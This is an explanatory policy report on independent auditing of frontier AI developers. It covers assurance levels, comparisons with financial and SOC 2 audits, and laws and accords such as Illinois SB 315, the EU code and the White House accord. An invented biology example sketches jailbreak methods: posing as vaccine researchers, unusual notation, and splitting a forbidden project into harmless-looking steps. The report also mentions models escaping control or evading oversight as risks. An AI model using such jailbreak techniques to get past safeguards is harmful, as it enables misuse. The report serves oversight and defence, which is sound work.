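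Financial auditing has the most developed version of the procedure. A company's managers prepare its accounts and claim that these fairly present its finances. The auditor checks that claim against accounting rules that neither the company nor the auditor wrote, so both know beforehand what counts as fair.

Auditors can't check every transaction in a large company, so they focus on where the accounts are most likely to be wrong by an amount that matters. That amount, which auditors call materiality, is the size of error that could change the mind of someone relying on the accounts. A common starting point is about 5% of pre-tax profit. At a company that sells long software contracts, auditors might spend weeks checking whether it booked revenue too early and an hour on petty cash.

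The auditor then chooses the evidence. They ask the bank directly for the company's balance and draw their own samples from complete records. If they pick 60 payments at random from the ledger and find that a manager approved every one, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all payments lack approval. The same arithmetic applies to failed jailbreak attempts, but it's less reliable there because there is no list of every possible attack to sample from.

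The auditor's conclusion has to take one of four forms. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are seriously wrong as a whole. A disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

The disclaimer would be especially useful for AI. Buck Shlegeris describes a dilemma for outsiders who rate developers. If they make their best guess when a company withholds information, companies benefit from hiding bad facts, but if they assume the worst, the company can dismiss them as ignorant. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers, first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the site less credible. An auditor who disclaims an opinion doesn't have to guess, but still tells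 readers that the company failed to support its claim. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have AI auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Independence rules also bar auditors from owning shares in a client or auditing systems they helped to design. Some rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish poor work. AI evaluators have no equivalent supervisor.

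### What a certificate leaves out

A SOC 2 audit applies this procedure to the controls a company uses to protect its systems and data. The company describes its system and claims that its controls meet criteria set by the American accountants' professional body, and an accounting firm tests the claim. For example, if the company claims to cancel departing employees' access within a day, the auditor gets a list of everyone who left, picks a sample and compares it with the access logs. This kind of test is part of a Type II report, which covers a period of months. METR's Type I report covers only the design of its controls.

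ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, and correct what goes wrong. A certification body reviews documents, interviews staff and samples records, then returns for regular checks.

The certificate doesn't establish that any model is safe. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help with a pathogen, and no minimum time filters must withstand an attack. The organisation decides which risks it will accept, and the certificate may cover only some of its activities. A certifier could confirm that a developer red-teams every model before release without knowing whether the red team was competent or whether the results should have stopped the release. The certificate still has some value, since a company that can't show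 who approved a release would struggle to get one.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that certificates and outside model tests cover company-wide governance or check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. They propose internal audit, in which an internal team checks the company's controls and reports to the board. The team could be wholly in-house or bring in outside specialists.

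An audit can examine the model, the technical systems around it, or governance. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks and versions keep appearing, and testing it requires scarce specialists. Governance changes more slowly, and an ordinary auditor already has most of the skills to examine it.

An internal audit team could follow every release, which an outsider with a few weeks can't do, but its reports go to the company's own board. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance, though the internal team's records would help an external auditor decide where to look.

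### The proposal for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the fullest plan so far for an external audit of an AI developer. Brundage, the lead author, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute isn't trying to become the auditor itself, although it plans some pilots. According to The Decoder, its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from more auditing, and employees of leading AI companies.

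The paper mainly argues that an auditor should examine the company rather than a single model. An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. They might test the safest product while the company uses a riskier version internally, or test a set of filters that the company changes a week later. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe when combined. Strong protections on a public product do little good if someone can steal the model from a poorly secured server.

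The auditor would examine models and the software around them, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because computing power that the company can't account for may have gone into an undisclosed training run. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The plan is mainly for models whose weights are secret and whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

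Few audits could cover all of this in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; some company documents and key staff | No glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true |
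| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several teams | Finds carelessness and selective reporting in the areas sampled, but could miss deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full view of all models and training data; the right to examine any system or decision | Finds most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs |
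| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, short-notice visits and several independent teams | Holds up even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and suggest that this group might include any company that produced a system in the past year no more than three months behind the state of the art. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure about both dates. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

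Money shouldn't be the main obstacle to a full independent audit. A $1 million audit would cost 0.5% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend on embedded evaluation.

Shlegeris criticises the paper for combining generating facts with analysing evidence, two jobs he would separate. The plan partly addresses this, because a lead auditor could hire separate specialists for each job and take responsibility for the overall conclusion. The lead auditor would still need to know enough about each subject to notice when a specialist's result doesn't support the claim.

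### Where existing work falls

Most of the external evaluations that AI companies already use fall short of the lowest level, AAL-1, although Fortune (2026) likened them to it. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and give METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report as one of the first examples. The other ratings below are estimates based on their criteria and the published terms.

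| Engagement | Closest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Below AAL-1 | Several versions of the model, but only four days and no reported evidence about the company |
| UK AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards | AAL-1, for safeguards only | Months of work with good access, but no review of OpenAI's decisions |
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report | AAL-1 | Internal evidence and written answers, with few ways to verify them |
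| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence | Internal models and monitoring at four companies, each of which could withdraw |
| Hugging Face inquiry | AAL-2 evidence about one incident | A nearly complete record and several interviews, but six days and a narrow scope |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Four months with training records, but OpenAI selects the material and approves the staff |
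| METR at Anthropic | AAL-2 is within reach | Broad access to systems and staff, with some categories protected |

To reach AAL-2, METR would have to take steps such as repeating some of Anthropic's tests and comparing the company's release decisions with its policies. METR could not reach AAL-3 under the current terms, because Anthropic protects some information and no outside body supervises the work.

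### One claim, examined twice

Suppose a developer claims that "our safeguards prevent expert misuse in biology". The case and its numbers are invented, but the methods are real.

The developer first hires a red team of biologists and jailbreak specialists. They pose as vaccine researchers, try unusual scientific notation, and split a forbidden project into steps that look harmless. In April, after 90 hours, the last method works on 14 of 20 test tasks. The team gives the developer its transcripts, an explanation of the method, and an expert's opinion of how much the answers would help. The developer changes its filters in May, and the team attacks them for another 200 hours without success.

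This is very useful to the developer, which has fixed a serious flaw. But the red team's report covers only the attacks the team tried on the version it had, and the developer still decides whether the claim is true.

An auditor would start with the wording of the developer's claim. If "prevent" means that misuse is impossible, the April result disproves the claim and the audit is over. The developer might instead claim that, from January to June, an expert would have needed at least 200 hours of work to get prohibited help through any route open to customers. The auditor can test that. They would also ask why 200 hours is enough and want the figure settled before seeing any results.

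The auditor would then list all the ways a customer could reach the model, including cloud services, fine-tuning and special programmes with weaker filters. A red team that attacks the public app may never learn that some of these exist. The auditor would also note which people the restated claim doesn't cover, such as employees, contractors and thieves. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, which no attack on the public product could have revealed.

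The auditor then reads the red team's full report and commissions a second attack from people the developer didn't choose. The auditor also checks that the filters tested are the ones customers get, and that those filters ran every day. They open accounts, use them as a malicious expert would, and see whether the developer's staff notice. They also ask who approved the safeguards, and whether any of the company's biologists objected.

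Auditors would also examine the tests of the model's underlying ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, suggests asking whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A reviewer should also check whether the developer argues in circles or treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

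Suppose 600 customers have permission to use weaker filters. The auditor draws 60 at random and finds that the developer never verified the identity of three. The best estimate is that 30 of the 600 customers (5%) are unverified, but the true number could be about 70. That error rate might be tolerable for late expense claims, but here even one unverified customer could misuse the weaker filters, so the auditor would want someone to check all 600.

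On these facts, if the logs show that the same filters had run since January, the auditor would give an adverse conclusion for the months before the May fix, because the fix doesn't make the developer's claim true for those months. For June, the auditor couldn't give a clean conclusion until someone had checked the remaining customers. If the developer had deleted its filter logs, the auditor might have to disclaim a conclusion for the whole period.

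Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. The public could get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. ISED recommends a similar split for adversarial tests. Evaluators would give the jailbreak method to the developer or a government institute, and publish only a general description that an attacker couldn't use.

### Reporting standards

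An auditor could also check how the developer reported its biology tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) provides a checklist for this. Developers should state which version of the model they tested and with which safeguards, how they scored the answers, how human experts performed, and how uncertain the result is. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion and how long they had to interpret the results before deployment. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement.

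STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. But the checklist makes a bad test easier to spot, and ISED shows why even one of its simpler items matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so it may be no better than one that scored 80.

### The seven questions again

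The table compares the usual terms of red teaming and embedded evaluation with those of a mature audit. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing as they define it didn't exist as of December 2025.

| Question | Red teaming | Embedded evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Usually the developer, which defines a successful attack | Evaluator and developer, with no common standard | Outside standards, or criteria agreed before the work starts |
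| Who sets the scope? | The developer, by agreement | Both sides; broad for METR at Anthropic, narrow at OpenAI | The auditor, based on risk, with exclusions stated |
| What evidence can the examiner demand? | What the developer agreed to supply | Internal material and staff, within the company's limits | Whatever the conclusion requires; a refusal counts against the company |
| Who pays, and who can dismiss the examiner? | Usually the developer | Accenture is paid by Anthropic, METR pays for itself; the company controls access | Usually the client, under independence rules; some propose a fund, insurers or a regulator |
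| What conclusion does the examiner owe? | A list of successful attacks, if any | Findings in no set form | An opinion in a set form, which may be adverse or a disclaimer |
| Who receives the report? | The developer; the public may get a summary | The developer and often the public, after redactions | The board, those entitled to rely on it and sometimes a regulator |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The developer decides | Mostly publicity | What the law or contract provides; investors and lenders may also act |

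An embedded evaluator could have better evidence than many auditors. What the evaluator mostly lacks is a common standard and a duty to conclude.

### What a checklist misses

The Frontier Model Forum says the purposes of third-party assessment are to confirm a developer's own work, test its conclusions by other methods, and add expertise the company lacks. Confirmation is the closest of these to an audit. It can mean repeating a test, reviewing its design, or following the developer's reasoning from the results to the decision to release.

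The Forum doesn't cover auditing more broadly. It lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. This protects secrets, but auditors often have to see more than they need before they can tell what is necessary. The Forum's caution isn't surprising, since its members are the companies that outsiders would examine.

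The Forum's report makes a good case for adversarial testing by describing how attackers can find weaknesses that tests agreed in advance would miss, such as a safeguard that blocks a direct request but allows the same request in another form. CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, relied on flaws that had first seemed useless, and an auditor could have checked off every protection on a list without finding the attack.

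Brundage and colleagues agree, and want attacks on safeguards to be a core part of an audit. They borrow the idea from penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their computer systems. They also want auditors to be free to change their methods and scope as they learn more. Such an audit would include red teaming and add a wider search for evidence and a conclusion from the auditors.

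### Objections

The lack of settled criteria is the most serious practical problem. Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both accepted and detailed enough, and that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague. The 200 hours in the biology example were not based on any standard. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results vary more as the scope widens from a model to a system of several agents.

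Auditors could start with questions that don't depend on this science, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it released the version it tested, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. Agreeing on how much biological risk is acceptable will take longer. Until then, a company could pass an audit by promising little, so an auditor should report when a commitment is too weak to mean much. California may help with the criteria. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate audit.

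There are also too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo and 21 to 50 at METR. They suggested training academics and pairing specialists with large professional firms. Ordinary auditors could do much of the governance work, but they couldn't judge a virology test. If a government required thorough audits of every developer immediately, many would probably be rushed. Some auditors might also refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford.

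An audit could also give false comfort. Even in finance, the public tends to think a clean opinion means there was no fraud, when auditors promise only reasonable assurance. An AI audit could also go out of date within days if the developer changed its filters. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. But their labels could mislead, because a company could advertise that it had "passed an audit" after AAL-1 work, which they admit wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Accountants call their limited-assurance work a review, which would be a better name for AAL-1.

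The best-documented objection is that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was checking work it had helped to design, for a client it badly wanted to keep. American law has since restricted such consulting, but PCAOB inspectors still find auditors who follow procedures without paying enough attention to the larger risks.

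Aviation has had similar trouble. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself on the regulator's behalf. In internal surveys of the employees who did this work, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

These cases are arguments against letting the client control the examiner, and they apply at least as strongly to today's AI testers, who have fewer protections than Enron's auditors had. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund AI auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues lean towards insurers and regulators but don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

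Someone would also have to supervise the auditors. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, though her firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A company can look for a lenient auditor, so the body could also have a second auditor, not chosen by the company, repeat an audit with the same access.

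## What laws and public commitments require

Illinois goes further than any other American state in requiring audits of frontier developers. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this duty as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. Other laws and public commitments also mention outsiders, but often require much less.

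### Three duties

A duty to disclose requires a developer to say whether outsiders tested its model. A duty to test requires the developer to have outsiders test it. A duty to be audited requires the developer to have an independent examiner check it against set requirements and report a conclusion.

A developer might release a powerful model after testing it only in-house and state in its system card that no outsiders took part. This would satisfy a requirement to disclose whether outsiders tested the model, but not a requirement to have them test it. An auditor might still find no violations if neither the law nor the company's own policy required outside testing.

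Illinois requires disclosure and an audit but doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model. The EU's code of practice calls for outside tests but not for an audit.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Duty involving outsiders | When it applies | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; the code covers only companies that sign it | Outside tests under the code, with exceptions | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
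| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same group | Disclosure | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same group | Disclosure and an annual audit | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
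| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Assessment by an outside "auditor or evaluator" | Signed September 2026, no deadline | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The largest developers | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Not law | $1 million per violation per day |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The company must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. The Act's articles let the company do all of this itself. One of the recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, mentions both internal and independent external testing.

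The duty to use external evaluators comes from the July 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for, experience testing models and good information security.

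A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. This is reasonable for small updates, but it relies on the company's own comparison. A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example with an open call lasting 20 business days, and finds no qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are few qualified evaluators, an honest search will sometimes fail. A company could also make its search fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

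The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a developer could argue that sending prompts to a finished model is enough. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels in an attempt to settle what counts as appropriate.

The company has to include the evaluators' findings in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If no outsider tested the model, the company has to explain which exception applied. After release, the company also has to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbour that independent researchers have asked for, although the company still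 chooses which evaluators get access.

Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that it complies in some other way. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which Illinois officials can't do under SB 315. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

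### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

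A developer could therefore comply by truthfully reporting that no outsiders were involved. Disclosure still helps readers notice gaps, such as the lack of an outside test of Astra's ability to do AI research. Disclosure would help more if developers had to report how many days the evaluators had, which version they tested and whether they agreed with the company's summary.

SB 53 also lets the state's attorney general penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise of outside testing becomes enforceable if the developer includes it in the framework. But the developer can avoid this risk by making only vague promises.

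Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, would have addressed how a company or a member of the public can tell whether an auditor is any good. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them. As introduced, neither bill required a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

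### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. Cooley compares the law to the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

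The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The audit requirement starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

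The framework covers catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The company must describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and decides whether to release a model. It must also cover its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Outside testers rarely get to examine internal use or that risk.

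The auditor checks whether the company has complied with all of this. They also check the transparency reports the company publishes with new models and the summaries of internal risks it sends to the state, normally every three months. The audit covers compliance with the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company can impose confidentiality requirements, restrict copying and note-taking, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Some of these restrictions are sensible for documents that would help a thief or a competitor, but an auditor who can't take proper notes will find it harder to support an adverse conclusion later.

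The company chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements where needed. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The auditor must explain their methods, the kinds of information they reviewed, any conflicts of interest and how they manage them. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. METR's early agreements with developers had no comparable requirements.

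Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

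Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law lets the company redact their copy too. Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes. The company must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, which could matter in a later court case.

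Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which apply if a company fails to have the audit done, doesn't publish what it must, or breaks its own framework. An adverse audit doesn't trigger a fine or stop a release, but it could give the attorney general most of the evidence for a case.

For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of its revenue. That fine is about the same as the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderately thorough audit. A company could treat such a fine as a business expense, although being sued for refusing an audit would probably do more harm to its reputation.

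### What Illinois leaves undefined

The biggest gap is in the criteria, because the law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company set its own danger thresholds and decide how to deal with them. If one developer promises at least 20 business days of outside testing for every major model and allows only 15 for one of them, the auditor would have to consider whether this was a material deviation. If a competitor promised no outside tests and carried out none, there would be no deviation to consider. The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since customers and journalists can compare them.

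The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for accounting, but they don't cover how to judge whether a safeguard against biological misuse works. The law doesn't define "substantially complied", so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same missed deadline. No state body accredits the auditors or checks their work.

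Davis Wright Tremaine calls the requirements on competence and conflicts of interest detailed. They are more detailed than what came before, but the law doesn't define "financial interest." Owning shares in the client clearly counts. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic and the free model use that METR accepts from developers are less clear cases. The law also sets no limit on how much other work an auditor can sell to the same client, and it doesn't stop a company from replacing an auditor after a harsh report.

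A right to "materials" might not include running a model or interviewing staff. An auditor could reasonably argue that interviews are needed to assess whether senior staff have real authority, but the company might disagree, and the law has no quick way to settle the dispute. The law's whistleblower section protects certain employees who report dangers to state officials, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant authority, but it doesn't list the auditor among them. An employee who is unsure whether another law protects them may say nothing. The researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned that this could happen with embedded evaluators.

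The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks and transparency. Companies must separately report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. An auditor would check whether the company followed its framework's plan for handling incidents, but isn't required to check whether it reported every incident on time.

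Legislators and officials have time to fix some of this before 2028. The state will charge the largest developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. It could pay for auditors with similar fees collected from the whole group, but the law doesn't provide for that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the US government's centre test its models, didn't sign.

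In the one-page AI accord released by the White House, each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

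This wording lets the company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and the company's own intentions serve as the criteria. A monitoring system meant to catch only half of all serious misbehaviour would therefore be operating as intended if it caught half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards.

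The outside assessor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. This is better than reporting to the team that built the model. But the four promises don't include publishing the findings or sending them to the government, so the public may never learn that an assessment went badly. They also don't include letting outsiders test a model before release, which companies promised in 2023.

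The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new regulatory requirements, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

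State law could make some of the accord enforceable. Starting in 2028, a company that had copied the accord's promises into the framework it publishes in Illinois would have to keep them or risk a penalty. A company that refused to include them would have to explain why it left promises it had made to the president out of a legal document.

OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for the accord, but Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's safeguards fits the accord's wording better than Goodfire's help for OpenAI's researchers does. The accord has no common standard, so each signatory can decide when it has done enough.

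### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. Under the bill as introduced, a federal official would license and oversee private verifiers, called independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have to retain one at all times.

The verifier would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it would have to judge whether the risk was acceptable as well as whether the company kept its promises. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), it would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This assessment is closer to what the public wants to know, but someone would still have to define "acceptable".

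PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for these "very large" developers at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, which would leave out some companies that Illinois covers. The federal penalty could be much larger than Illinois's, because it could grow by $1 million for each day a violation continued.

By 1 December, the bill hadn't become law and Trahan was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version is expected to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

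Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump will still be president. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in frontier safety bills but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said at a panel in December that he didn't expect a bill to become law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

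### Attempts to override state law

Congress could also weaken the state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. That could have ended the Illinois audit requirement before anyone carried out an audit.

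On 19 November, Trahan proposed to replace this clause with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is unclear how a court would compare the Illinois law with the original federal bill. Illinois requires audits of more companies, but the federal bill's verifier would ask a harder question and its fines could be higher.

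In case a federal law is passed, the Illinois act lets officials accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, provided the federal rules require equivalent audits and incident reports. The White House accord doesn't appear to qualify, since it isn't binding and doesn't include incident reporting.

The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws.

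None of these is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts haven't settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The Illinois law could still face a similar lawsuit before 2028.

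Political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a lawsuit. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. The bill, which would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

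### Self-policing or statute

Supporters of self-policing can point to the lack of good criteria for AI audits. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A law that set a detailed test today might soon be out of date, while companies could update a voluntary standard in weeks.

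This is a good argument against writing pass marks for virology tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring audits at all, because an auditor can already check whether a company kept its own promises. The accord's signatories promised outside assessments even though the accord has the same problem with criteria.

The industry also objects to having different rules in each state. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. Schruers worries most about smaller businesses, but the Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three state laws on frontier models are also fairly similar. If ten states required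 ten different audits, compliance could become a real burden, and a common federal standard would then make sense.

Vice President JD Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation can give evaluators better access than a law would. METR's terms at Anthropic go beyond what Illinois requires, for example by letting METR object publicly to redactions. Companies might become more guarded if everything an evaluator saw could be used in a lawsuit.

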